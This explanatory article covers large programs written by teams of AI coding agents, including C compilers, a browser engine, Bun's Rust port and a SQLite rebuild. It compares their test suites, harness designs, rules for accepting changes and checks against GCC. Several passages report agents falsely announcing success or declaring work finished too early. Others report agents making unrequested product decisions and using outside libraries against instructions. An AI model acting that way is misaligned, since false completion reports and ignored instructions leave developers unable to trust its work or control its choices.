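# Compilers, browsers and other large programs built by teams of AI agents against existing test suites

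## The systems that agents built, and the tests they were built against

In 2025 and 2026, software companies and university researchers began using groups of AI agents to write very large programs with little human help. The programs include C compilers, a web browser, a database engine and a new version of Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. A group of agents may work for days or weeks and produce more code than any person could read in that time, so developers usually judge the code by running an existing test suite. The software developer Simon Willison predicted at the start of 2026 that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, explaining that "the cheat code is the conformance suites". Within days Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced an experimental browser that its agents had written in about a week.

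Announcements of this kind tend to give a line count and a pass rate. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reported a compiler of 100,000 lines with a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reported a change of more than a million lines and a pass rate of 100%. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there.)

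If agents write a million lines of code and nearly every test passes, the program has at least given the right answers on the inputs in the suite. But a compiler also has to handle C programs that aren't in the suite, and a browser has to handle the rest of the web. Carlini had already seen this gap with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, which produced a compiler that could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Carlini warns that when agents work unsupervised, people can easily see passing tests and assume the program is finished, when it rarely is.

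### Terms

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to read files, edit code and run commands. Given a failing test, it might open the relevant source file, change a line, run the test again, read the new error and repeat. The harness is the software that starts the agents, gives them tasks, runs tests and merges their changes. It can be very simple. The core of Carlini's harness is a few lines of shell script that start a new Claude session whenever the last one ends.

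A conformance suite checks a program against a published standard and is usually meant for many implementations. A test for C might divide −7 by 2 and check that the result is −3, because the C standard has required rounding towards zero since 1999. A regression suite is the set of tests that one project has gathered to check that what used to work still works. Bun's includes a test that gives its parser for TOML, a configuration format, 25,000 nested tables and checks that the parser reports an error instead of crashing.

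An oracle is any source of the right answer for a test. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an example from an operating system that a single Claude agent wrote. A test entered the command "build" and compared the screen with a stored copy of the expected text, which was the oracle. The screen showed "uild", because the agent's compiler had read the code for a backspace as the letter b. Without the stored text, the test would have missed the bug, because the machine had not crashed or printed an error. A trusted program can also be an oracle. For example, someone can compile the same file with both the new compiler and GCC, the standard free compiler on Linux, and compare what the two resulting programs print.

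The pass rate is the number of tests passed divided by the number run. If the harness skips 100 tests in a suite of 1,000 and the program passes 891 of the rest, the pass rate is 99%, though the program has passed only 89% of the suite.

### What compilers and browser engines do

A compiler translates code written in a language such as C into instructions for a particular kind of processor. It usually outputs assembly, which is text with one processor instruction per line. Most compilers also try to make the resulting program fast by removing useless calculations or keeping values where the processor can reach them quickly.

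An assembler turns that text into the binary codes the processor executes and writes them to an object file. This work is more mechanical than compiling, but the encoding must be exact. In Monperrus's system, one instruction encoded without a prefix corrupted the file system.

A linker joins object files and libraries into one program. When code in one file calls a function in another, the compiler cannot determine the function's memory address, so the linker fills it in.

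People often use "compiler" to mean the compiler, assembler and linker together, so the claim that agents wrote one "from scratch" can be ambiguous. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker because the agents' own were still buggy. The published repository does contain the agents' versions of both, as *CCC vs GCC* (2026) noted three days after the announcement.

A browser engine turns the files that make up a web page into a picture on the screen. It reads the page's text and structure (HTML) and its styling rules (CSS), works out where every box and line of text belongs, and draws them. It also runs the page's JavaScript, which can change any of this at any moment. Building an engine is so much work that nearly every browser uses Blink, WebKit or Gecko.

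### The main builds

The table covers the four best-known builds and a fifth that resembles them. Carlini's agents wrote CCC, short for Claude's C Compiler. FastRender is Cursor's browser engine. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes it but gives no cost, test suite or pass rate; Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 powered it. The compiler jcc comes from *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, by Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, who call their harness EvoX Genesis. The table also includes Cursor's later attempt to rebuild SQLite, a small and very widely used database engine, which Lin (2026) ran with four mixtures of models in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*.

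| Build | Date | Models | Agents | Running time | Cost | Lines of code | Tests used | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastRender | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Hundreds at once | Close to a week | Unpublished | Over 1 million | Unpublished | Screenshot; pass rate unpublished | Lin, Fortune |
| CCC | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 at once, nearly 2,000 sessions | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | 100,000 | GCC torture tests and other compiler suites; real projects | 99% on most suites; builds a bootable Linux 6.9 | Carlini |
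| Bun in Rust | Merged May 2026, announced July | Claude Fable 5 (pre-release) | About 64 at peak | 11 days | About $165,000 | 535,496 of Zig before; 1,009,272 added | Bun's own suite | 100% on six platforms | Sumner |
| SQLite in Rust | July 2026 | GPT-5.5; Grok 4.5; Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 with Composer 2.5 | Planners and workers in a swarm | 4 hours to the first comparison, then on to completion | $1,339 to $10,565 | 4,645 (Opus mix); 9,908 (Fable mix) | sqllogictest, held out | 73% to 85% at 4 hours; later 100% | Lin |
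| jcc | August 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,065 over the whole run | 123.4 hours | $44.38 | 219,676 of Rust | c-testsuite, LLVM test programs, random programs, LZ4, SQLite | 220 of 220; 32 of 36; 93 of 100; all LZ4 and SQLite checks | Huang and colleagues |

The figures in some of these columns are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues count comments and blank lines, while Sumner's figure for the old Zig code excludes comments. The million lines given for the Bun port are those the change added; by July the Rust code had about 780,000 lines. A longer program is also not necessarily more complete. With Fable 5 as planner, Cursor's old and new harnesses both produced a database that passed the whole suite, but Lin counted 64,305 lines of engine code from the old harness and 9,908 from the new one.

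The costs cover model use but not human work, which was substantial in at least two cases. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and the agents' working environment, and Sumner watched over the agents for most of the 11 days. Model prices surely explain part of the gap between $44 and $20,000 for a C compiler, and the projects' different goals explain another part. Carlini's agents worked until their compiler could build the Linux kernel, while the largest real program in jcc's record is SQLite.

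The table omits two builds from the autumn of 2026 because one agent at a time did nearly all the work. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes how Claude, mainly Opus 5.5, wrote a browser of about 400,000 lines and another 500,000 lines of tests in seven weeks. The project began with agents working in parallel, but they edited the same files and used up their token allowance on conflicts. Within days, Rašić limited the work to one agent and one feature at a time. The other build, Monperrus's operating system from November, is much smaller, but the agent also wrote the assembler, C compiler and linker that build it.

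*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set 20 long programming tasks to 13 combinations of agent and model, including models newer than CCC's, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. One task, similar to CCC's, is to write a C compiler in Rust, which is checked against GCC with 896 tests. Agents had between 2 and 10 hours per task, whereas CCC took two weeks. An attempt counted only if it passed all of the task's final checks, so a compiler that passed 99% of the tests could still count as a failure. Every combination solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

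### The test suites

GCC's developers have collected the GCC torture tests over decades, and keep them in GCC's source tree. The tests are a few thousand short C files, many containing code that once made GCC crash or produce wrong output. Some only have to compile, while others have to run and finish normally. The developers run this second group at several optimisation levels because many faults appear at only one. The tests serve as a regression suite for GCC. When used on another compiler, they are something like a conformance suite, but slanted towards mistakes GCC has made and towards GCC's own extensions to C.

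The c-testsuite is a much smaller public collection of short programs, each in a single file with its expected output, which developers of small C compilers have pooled to check basic language features. Huang and colleagues report 220 cases, all of which passed. Their LLVM cases come from the test programs of LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler, and jcc's four failures there all involved GNU extensions that it does not support by design. The random programs in the table come from Csmith, a generator that can produce any number of them. The group kept one set of 100 and reran it after repairs.

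Engineers at the browser companies and many outside contributors maintain web-platform-tests, the shared conformance suite for HTML, CSS and the programming interfaces that pages use. Its roughly two million individual checks are meant to catch places where an engine departs from the standards or from other engines. It is the obvious test for a browser written by agents, but Lin reported no score on it when announcing FastRender. Rašić deliberately left it out and gave the agent a list of websites that had to work. The nearest published figure comes from a separate, narrower project, in which Huang and colleagues used agents to write a software version of WebGL, the web's interface for 3D graphics. It passed 2,017 of 2,019 conformance pages.

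Bun's developers built up its test suite as they developed Bun, to stop old bugs from returning. Sumner counts 60,624 tests in 4,174 files on Debian Linux, making 1,386,826 separate checks, and 57,337 tests on Windows, making about a million. The suite includes tests for memory leaks, tests that start some 10,000 processes, and one that edits a running web project 100 times to see whether each change arrives. The tests are written in TypeScript and exercise Bun from outside, so they could run unchanged when the underlying code moved from Zig to Rust.

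Cursor tested its SQLite rebuild with sqllogictest, which holds millions of database queries with known answers, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The suite was held out, meaning the agents could not see or run it during development. Lin writes that the swarm never learned it existed. The agents for CCC, jcc and Bun, by contrast, could run the main suites and work on whatever failed.

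### Three kinds of task

The SQLite rebuild and the Bun port gave agents very different things to start from, but reports often treat such projects as the same kind of achievement. The Decoder, for instance, ends its account of the SQLite rebuild by citing the Bun port as a sign that such runs are no longer only experiments.

Cursor's agents worked from a specification. They received SQLite's 835-page manual but had no access to the source code, the tests, a working copy of SQLite or the internet. The jcc agents also worked mostly from a specification. Their main target was the C11 standard, and they were not allowed to translate or link the source code of Clang or LLVM. Where the tests don't cover a behavior, a program written this way depends on how well the agents read the specification and on what they remember of similar programs from training.

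An agent that reimplements an existing program copies its behaviour without copying its code. The agent can run the original to check behaviour that no manual specifies. Rašić's agent writes a small test page, opens it in Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, and then makes its own browser do the same. On the BBC's site, the agent's browser placed all 2,745 elements within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. In one SWE-Marathon task, agents write a new version of a tool that helps code editors analyse Java, and Desai and colleagues score it with 68,186 comparisons against the existing tool. The original's quirks count as correct in such a task, even where they differ from a standard.

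CCC falls between these two. The agents had no internet access and wrote a new compiler for a language with a published standard. But Carlini asked for compatibility with GCC, and GCC became the test oracle when the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel.

In a translation, agents start from existing source code. For the Bun port, they turned 1,448 Zig files into Rust one by one, and Sumner wanted the result to look like a mechanical conversion, with the same architecture and as few changes in behaviour as possible. The Zig version already passed the test suite, so the agents didn't have to work out a design that would. Where no test covered the code, they could still follow the Zig version, which people were already using every day. A perfect score on Bun's tests is therefore poor evidence that agents could have designed Bun, but better evidence that the Rust version behaves like the Zig one.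 The exception is code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which caused most of the port's known regressions.

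## How tests divide the work among agents and decide which changes are kept

Writing a compiler or a browser involves far more text than a language model can take in at once, so a harness has to spread the work over many sessions, and usually over many agents. It must give each agent something different to do and have a rule for when one agent's change enters the code that all the others build on. Carlini's harness for CCC used failing tests to divide most of the work.

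### One change to CCC

Carlini put each of the 16 agents in its own container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate Linux machine. The agents shared one central repository in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. A Git commit records a set of changes, and a merge combines changes from separate copies of the code. No agent was in charge of the others, and the agents could not message each other.

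Suppose that CCC rejects some valid "if" statements. An agent's fix would go through these steps:

1. A shell loop starts a new Claude session in a fresh container, and the agent copies the central repository. The prompt tells it to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of what it is doing, work out what to do next and continue until the compiler is perfect.
2. The agent remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so it reads the progress notes that Carlini's instructions require agents to keep. If an earlier agent got stuck on the same bug, the notes may list the approaches that failed.
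3. It looks for a failing test and usually picks what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. In Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the published repository, each integration test is a folder with a C program and the output and exit code that the program should produce.
4. It claims the task by adding a lock, which is a text file with a name such as parse_if_statement.txt, to the folder current_tasks. If another agent has just claimed the same task, Git refuses the second claim and the agent has to choose something else.
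5. It edits the compiler and reruns the test until the test passes.
6. It fetches the other agents' latest changes, merges them with its own and pushes the result to the central repository. Agents often changed the same lines, but according to Carlini, Claude could sort out the conflicts.
7. It deletes the lock, and the loop starts another session in a new container.

Carlini says that agents spent significant time finding their bearings when they started from nothing, but long sessions can also waste time. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) let single agents work on three hard programming tasks for 8 to 12 hours, until their scores were rising only slowly. They then compared resuming the old session with starting a chain of fresh ones from the same code. The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, though in five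 of them the final scores were close. In the sixth, the resumed session spent its first hour checking syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed only the same tests. Fresh sessions gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour.

### Fast tests and full tests

An agent also has to read whatever the tests print, and thousands of lines of output would crowd out the code it is working on. So Carlini had the tests print a few lines at most and write the rest to a log file. Each error in the log has the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so an agent can find it with a text search. The harness also computes the totals in advance so that agents don't have to count failures themselves.

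Claude can't tell how much time has passed, and left alone it would spend hours running tests. Carlini added a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent's sample stays the same from run to run, so if a test in it goes from passing to failing, a change in the code caused it. The samples differ between agents, so together the agents cover much more of the suite than any one of them does.

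If 16 agents each draw 10% of the tests independently, the chance that a given test is in at least one sample is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. With 1% samples it is about 15%. But the agent that makes a change sees only its own sample. If the change breaks 20 tests, a 10% sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If it breaks a single test, the chance is 10%. The fast option is therefore much more likely to catch a change that breaks the whole compiler than one that damages a single feature.

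Near the end of the project, new features started to break old ones frequently. Carlini doesn't say whether the samples were to blame. He added continuous integration, which automatically tests new commits, and stricter enforcement so that a commit could not break existing code. Even so, when he tried to get the compiler past its remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes frequently broke what already worked. His account is consistent with two explanations: the checks may have let some damage through, or they may have blocked it and the agents could not find a change that would pass.

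### Why a list of failing tests is easy to share

A suite with hundreds of failing tests can serve as a to-do list. Each item is small and has an obvious end point, and many concern different parts of the program. Agents can split up the list without a plan or a manager, and Carlini calls parallel work trivial in this case. Once CCC passed 99% of its test suite, each agent tried to get it to compile a different small open-source project, such as SQLite, Redis or Lua.

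Compiling the Linux kernel could not be divided this way because it was a single test of whether the kernel started. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents achieved no more than one until Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, which left each agent with different files to fix.

Lyu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a more controlled comparison between an agent working alone and one that could start helpers. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, agents write a Python library and the tests check its modules separately. After five minutes, libraries written with helpers passed 47% of the tests, and those written by single agents passed 17%. In ProgramBench, the tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has written the file that joins the modules. Helpers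 gave no early lead there, and the main agent wrote the joining file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for a single agent.

By the end, the helpers had added about three percentage points on NL2Repo and one on ProgramBench, at more than three times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better, which counts against the assumption that 16 agents must produce a better program than one agent with the same budget. But the results don't show that one agent could have written CCC in two weeks. The average run lasted well under an hour, and the agents could not see the tests, so they had no list of failures to divide up. The helpers also added more on the hard ProgramBench tasks.

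A poor division of work can make the program worse. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compared several ways of splitting coding projects. On one benchmark, the agent teams built into Claude Code finished fastest and cost least, but passed only 16.3% of the tests, fewer than agents working in sequence. The paper's method, which gives closely connected files to the same agent, did better on speed, cost and pass rate.

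Lyu and colleagues describe a coordination failure among agents writing an interpreter for the Lua language. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a helper. Some libraries needed access to the core's call stack, the list of functions currently running, but no agent was assigned to provide that access. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the group's version failed, and 69 of those needed the call stack.

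### Cursor's sequence of designs

Lin has never described a list of failing tests for FastRender. Interviewed in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), he named other sources of feedback. The repository included copies of the web standards, the Rust compiler rejected many kinds of faulty code, and at an earlier stage agents compared screenshots with a reference image. An agent can use these to detect that something is wrong, but they don't come divided into hundreds of small tasks. An agent had to divide the work, and Cursor tried several designs before finding one that worked.

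The project began with a single agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan for a browser engine, then repeatedly telling it to "keep going". The model lost track of what it was doing and often announced success when it was far from finished. Lin then had the agent map which parts depended on which, and manually started other agents to work on those parts. This produced more code but not much better results, since the agents couldn't communicate or comment on the project as a whole.

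Cursor then gave all agents equal status and a shared file where they could see what the others were doing and claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. They spent most of their time waiting, and twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three.

Carlini's agents also used locks and had no manager, but he reports no similar bottleneck. One likely reason is that each of his locks covered a single task, whereas Cursor's agents all had to wait for the same file. Carlini's agents could also see from failing tests what needed doing, while Cursor's had to work that out among themselves.

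Cursor's next version used optimistic concurrency control, a method from database design. Any agent could read the file at any time, but its attempt to change the file failed if another agent had changed it since that agent last read it. Agents no longer had to wait for a lock, but Lin found that they still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible for the hard parts. They could work for a long time without making progress.

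So Cursor introduced separate roles. A planner set out the approach and what the agents should deliver, and an executor was responsible for carrying out the plan and started workers for individual tasks. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether the job was complete or needed another round. Lin says this resolved many of the coordination problems, but each round could go only as fast as its slowest worker. Because all the planning came first, agents that went in a bad direction often could not correct course until the next round.

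Cursor tried to make the system more flexible by removing the judge and having the executor run continuously and do the planning too. Lin lists nine jobs this agent then had, including research, planning, reviewing code and deciding whether the project was complete. It slept at random, stopped running agents, wrote code itself and declared the work finished too early. Lin attributes this to the agent having too much to do.

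The final design has planners at several levels. A root planner is responsible for everything in the user's instructions but writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker gets one task and its own copy of the repository, and knows nothing about the other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report to the planner that set the task, including any concerns and any departures from the instructions, and the planner uses this to decide what to do next. Cursor also removed an integrator, an agent that had checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. (Lin's two accounts differ on the judge: the earlier one still describes it as part of the system that built the browser.)

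Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with about 300 on each machine. During the interview, one machine was working on CSS, with 9 planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. Most commits did not conflict with others, which Lin credits to how the planners split up the work.

Cursor's old system did far worse on a smaller program. When Cursor later ran it on its SQLite task with Grok 4.5, the agents made 68,000 commits in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, according to The Decoder. In a single file, 1,173 agents caused 7,771 conflicts. Unlike a browser, a small database engine probably has too few separate parts to keep hundreds of agents apart. Planners also unknowingly duplicated each other's work, so the run ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database's query language.

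Cursor's newer system made about one seventieth as many commits in that time as the old one and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts during the whole test. Its planners record decisions in shared design documents, the code refers to those documents, and the compiler checks the references. A neutral agent resolves any conflicts between changes. After four hours, the new system's databases passed more tests than the old system's with every mixture of models, so the number of commits is a poor measure of how much an agent swarm has achieved.

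### Three rules for accepting a change

Cursor at first wanted every commit to be completely correct. Lin found that a single typo or small interface change could then halt the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix it, and many got in each other's way. Cursor then let agents commit small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin says the error rate stayed small and constant but gives no figure. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. The repository had nearly 30,000 commits by late January, so the average over the one-week run was at most about 180 an hour.

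A later run provides some support for Lin's confidence that errors don't pile up. Agents split the browser into many separate packages, which badly broke the code, but within a few days they had made progress towards getting it working again. The split also made the system several times faster, because hundreds of agents compiling one huge program had been overloading the disks.

The drawback of this rule is that nobody can be sure whether the program works at a given moment. If the newest version doesn't compile, no one can test it. If it compiles but fails a test, an agent can't easily tell whether the failure comes from its own change or another agent's unfinished one. A steady error rate is also reassuring only about errors that agents notice. A compile error hinders every agent until one of them fixes it, but misplaced text on a web page may go unnoticed. Lin suggests keeping a separate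 "green" branch, where an agent would regularly copy the code and repair it before release. By July, Lin was describing the browser as a proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

Carlini's integration checks were stricter. Once they were in place, a commit was not supposed to enter the shared code if it broke something that worked before. Testing takes time, and CCC's agents made commits much more slowly than Cursor's. The published repository has 3,982 commits, some possibly made after the announcement, which works out to at most about 12 an hour over two weeks. CCC also had far fewer agents, so the checks explain only part of the difference. The checks gave Carlini some assurance that each new version still passed what earlier versions had passed, but only for behaviour they tested, and only in the last part of the project.

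In Genesis, the harness behind jcc, another agent decides. Huang and colleagues describe each agent's starting point as a pair (v, p), where v is an accepted version of the project and p is a folder. The agent can read the whole project but may change only what is in its folder. It can pass part of the job to a child agent in a subfolder q:

(v, p) ⇝ (v, q)

The version stays the same, because nobody has accepted anything new yet. The child works on its own copy and returns its changes with a report. Its parent looks at compiler messages and regression tests, and checks that the child kept to its folder and that the change fits with the rest. It can then accept the change, ask for more work or reject it. Acceptance creates a new version:

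(v, p) → (v′, p′)

p′ is normally the same folder as p, unless the change moved or renamed it. Later agents start from v′ and inherit its code, tests and the notes for each folder.

The group could place 1,015 of jcc's recorded sessions in this hierarchy. Of these, 929 (92%) left commits in the final version's Git history, 78 changed nothing, and 5 made changes that were left out. Git data were missing for the other 3. The 92% figure doesn't measure whether the work was correct or how much of it survived, since a commit stays in Git's history even if later agents rewrite every line of it. Parents may have left out so few sessions' changes because the work was good or because they were lenient. But in at least one case, an agent committed 74,107 lines of compiler output by mistake, and its parent removed them three seconds later.

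Review by a parent is slow. On average, between five and six agents were active at once, with a peak of 29, and the main line of jcc's history advanced 327 times in 123 hours, about once every 23 minutes. Each advance could include the work of several agents, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the rate of Cursor's commits. Review may not have been the main cause of the delay, since many parts of a compiler have to wait for other parts anyway.

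Review also let some regressions through. Agents built the group's WebGL renderer under the same harness, and Huang and colleagues ran the complete conformance suite on it several times. Between two of these runs, 39 pages of the WebGL 2 tests went from failing to passing, but five that had passed began to fail. The later full run revealed these regressions, and all the WebGL 2 pages passed in the final version.

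A reviewer that chooses its own tests can easily miss this kind of damage. Lyu and colleagues looked at 15 cases in which a group of agents broke working features by editing code that every input passes through. In 14 of them, the agent tested its edit, but not on any input the edit had broken. One agent was building a compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, and added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every import line in Solidity contains such a string, but the agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs. Single agents made the same kind of mistake, but groups broke their code more often and more severely. Two of the 30 long group runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 long single-agent runs.

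Somebody chose the inputs in a fixed regression suite before the edit, without knowing what the agent would change. This is the best argument for Carlini's rule over the other two, at least for a program that already has a good suite. Cursor's tolerance makes more sense early on for a new browser with little working code to protect, provided someone runs the full tests later. Nobody has compared the three rules on the same program with the same models, so the differences in speed may come as much from the models and the number of agents as from the rules.

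### What people still did

Lin told Willison that the longest Cursor run lasted about a week, and that once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. In that narrow sense, FastRender was more autonomous than CCC. The agents also made product decisions that nobody had asked for. One switched off JavaScript because the engine wasn't ready. Another brought in QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, to avoid waiting for the agents that were writing a new one.

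People steered the agents between runs by rewriting the instructions. Cursor first told the agents to implement the web standards, and they spent their effort on obscure features that pages rarely use. Cursor had also left reasonable speed implicit in the instructions, so it had to ask for it explicitly and enforce time limits. An early version without JavaScript had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin calls a failure of the original specification. The agents also used outside libraries for parts they could have written themselves, although they were told to build the browser from scratch. For a later run, Cursor listed the libraries they must not use.

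Lin also found that the instruction "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish, and that planners were much more ambitious when asked for "20-100 tasks" than when asked for many tasks. FastRender's agents carried out instructions autonomously for a week at a time, but people judged the results and decided what to change in the next run.

For jcc, people wrote the specification, chose the outside test suites and set limits, such as how many levels deep the agents could delegate. They also set milestones during development and started the second phase of the run after about 24 hours. Between these interventions, the agents divided the work, wrote and debugged the code, and decided what to accept. Huang and colleagues are therefore right to call local acceptance decisions autonomous. But the specification and outside suites already defined most of what counted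 as a working compiler, so the agents did not have to decide that.

Agents that write their own tests may never test a feature they have left out. kiankyars (2026), a developer who had Claude, Codex and Gemini build a small database engine modelled on SQLite, reported that it passed 282 unit tests, all written by AI. When the developer later ran the existing sqllogictest suite, the engine passed 64 queries but failed most of a file of more than 1,000, largely because it didn't support parts of the query language such as subqueries.

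Carlini kept supplying CCC's agents with outside tests. He looked for good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs with CCC, and designed new tests to catch mistakes he saw the agents making. He also specified parts of the compiler's design and gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, making the compiler faster or criticising its structure. According to the only paragraph of Anthropic's repository notes written by a person, the human role is to write test cases for Claude to pass, without ever debugging alongside it or commenting on the quality of its code. The same paragraph advises people not to use the compiler and warns that "None of it has been validated for correctness."

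*Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (Edwards, 2026) describes the agents as working "with minimal supervision", while warning of key caveats. The phrase is accurate for the programming, since Claude wrote all the code and chose most of its own tasks. But Carlini supervised the tests closely throughout the project and used them to decide what the agents would work on. The agents also depended on him when the tests stopped being useful, as happened with the Linux kernel.

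## Comparing output with an existing implementation when the tests run out

A kernel that doesn't start gives an agent much less information about a bug than a failing test in a compiler suite, which usually points to one small C program. Linux consists of thousands of C files, and if a compiler mistranslates one line in one of them, the machine may hang. All 16 of Carlini's agents kept fixing the same bug because no test could show which other files CCC was getting wrong. But GCC could already compile every file correctly, so Carlini used it to narrow the search.

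### Finding one bad file

A linker can join object files from different compilers, as long as both follow the same conventions for things like passing arguments to functions. A kernel can therefore be partly CCC's work and partly GCC's. Carlini's method was roughly this:

1. Choose a random set of the kernel's files. Compile these with CCC and the rest, which is most of the kernel, with GCC.
2. Link everything and start the kernel.
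3. If it works, the problem isn't in CCC's files, so choose another set.
4. If it fails, recompile some of CCC's files with GCC and try again, until only a few suspects remain.
5. Fix the bug in CCC and return to step 1, until CCC can compile every file.

Carlini doesn't say how the harness chose which files to give back to GCC, but halving the set is an efficient way. Suppose the kernel has eight files and CCC miscompiles only file 7:

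| Attempt | Compiled with CCC | Compiled with GCC | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Works |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Fails |
| 3 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | Works |
| 4 | 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Fails |
| 5 | 7 | All others | Fails |

Doubling the number of files adds at most two attempts, so 4,096 files would need no more than 24.

Early on, CCC probably miscompiled many files, which is a good reason to let GCC compile most of the kernel. If CCC miscompiles 50 files and each file has an even chance of going to CCC, the kernel will start about once in a quadrillion attempts. If CCC gets only 2% of the files, the kernel will start 36% of the time, and each failure leaves only a few files to check. Because the files were assigned at random, different agents also tended to run into different bugs.

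### Two files that fail only together

Even when CCC could compile every file, Carlini still had to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. He doesn't say what caused these failures, but they could come from how the compilers pass numbers between files. Suppose one file passes a small number to a function in another file and leaves old data in the unused part of the processor's register. If GCC clears that data both when sending and when receiving a number, and CCC does neither, the kernel works when GCC compiles at least one of the files and fails only when CCC compiles both.

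Simple halving can't find such a pair if the two files land in different halves, because each half works. Delta debugging can. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, introduced the method to find out which of many changes had broken a program. When both halves work but the whole fails, the method searches each half in turn while leaving all of the other half in place. In the kernel's case, "in place" means compiled with CCC. If files 3 and 6 fail only together, the search goes like this:

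| Attempt | Compiled with CCC | Kernel | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Works | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Works | The cause must involve both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | Works | |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5–8 | Fails | |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | Fails | File 3 is needed |
| 6 | 1–4 and 5, 6 | Fails | |
| 7 | 1–4 and 5 | Works | File 6 is needed |

This takes seven attempts, whereas testing every possible pair of the eight files would take 28. Small random sets would rarely include both files in a failing pair. If each file has a 10% chance of being compiled with CCC, both files in a given pair will be compiled with it only 1% of the time. This may be why the failing pairs remained after the agents had fixed the single-file bugs.

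Zeller's delta debugging is guaranteed to find the smallest set of files that causes a failure only if adding files to a failing set never stops the failure, there is only one cause, and every attempt gives a clear result. Kernels don't always meet these conditions. When there are several causes, the method finds one of them, and an agent can fix it and search again. When a mixture of files doesn't link, the result is unclear, and an extended version of the method tries smaller sets, which can take up to twice as many attempts. Zeller used delta debugging to find, within a few hours, one harmful change among 178,000 changed lines in a debugger.

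The x86 build of Linux still uses GCC for one part. An x86 machine starts Linux by running a small piece of 16-bit code, which Linux limits to 32 kilobytes. CCC's compiled version of that code was more than 60 kilobytes, so CCC calls GCC to compile it instead. Carlini reports that CCC compiles the whole kernel itself for ARM and RISC-V processors.

### Agreement within a tolerance

In the kernel method, developers use GCC to locate faults but check only whether the kernel works. When two programs do the same calculation, a developer can compare their answers directly. Huang and colleagues did this with MESA (Modules for Experiments in Stellar Astrophysics), a widely used collection of Fortran code for simulating the lives of stars. Agents using the same model as for jcc rewrote selected parts of 13 modules in Rust. The run took 33 hours and cost $10.64 in model use. Including tests, the 13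 modules contain 139,414 lines of Fortran, and the agents wrote 89,946 lines of Rust.

Two correct programs can give slightly different results here because computers round calculations with fractions. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The group ran six workloads in both languages, reduced the results of each to a single number, a checksum, and by default allowed a relative difference of up to 10⁻⁸, or one part in 100 million.

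| Workload | Relative difference | Speed of Rust version (Fortran = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear burning | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.55 |
| Equation-of-state lookup | None | 1.60 |
| Opacity lookup | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.98 |
| Two-dimensional interpolation | 4.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1.58 |
| Differential equations (ROS2) | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.30 |
| Newton's method | None | 6.87 |

All six are within the limit. (The speeds are less certain: in a separate batch of 40 runs, the Rust version of nuclear burning was only 1.23 times as fast.)

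ROS2 has the smallest difference apart from the two exact matches, but it is the weakest evidence. The workload simulates a reaction between three substances 50 times, each time starting with one unit of the first substance, and adds up the final amounts. The total mass never changes, so the answer should be 50. A solver that turned too much of one substance into another, or did nothing, would still get 50. The group also checked the three amounts separately, but the published errors are for two other Rust solvers. The reference values came from one of those solvers at a stricter setting, not from MESA, and were cross-checked with the scientific library SciPy.

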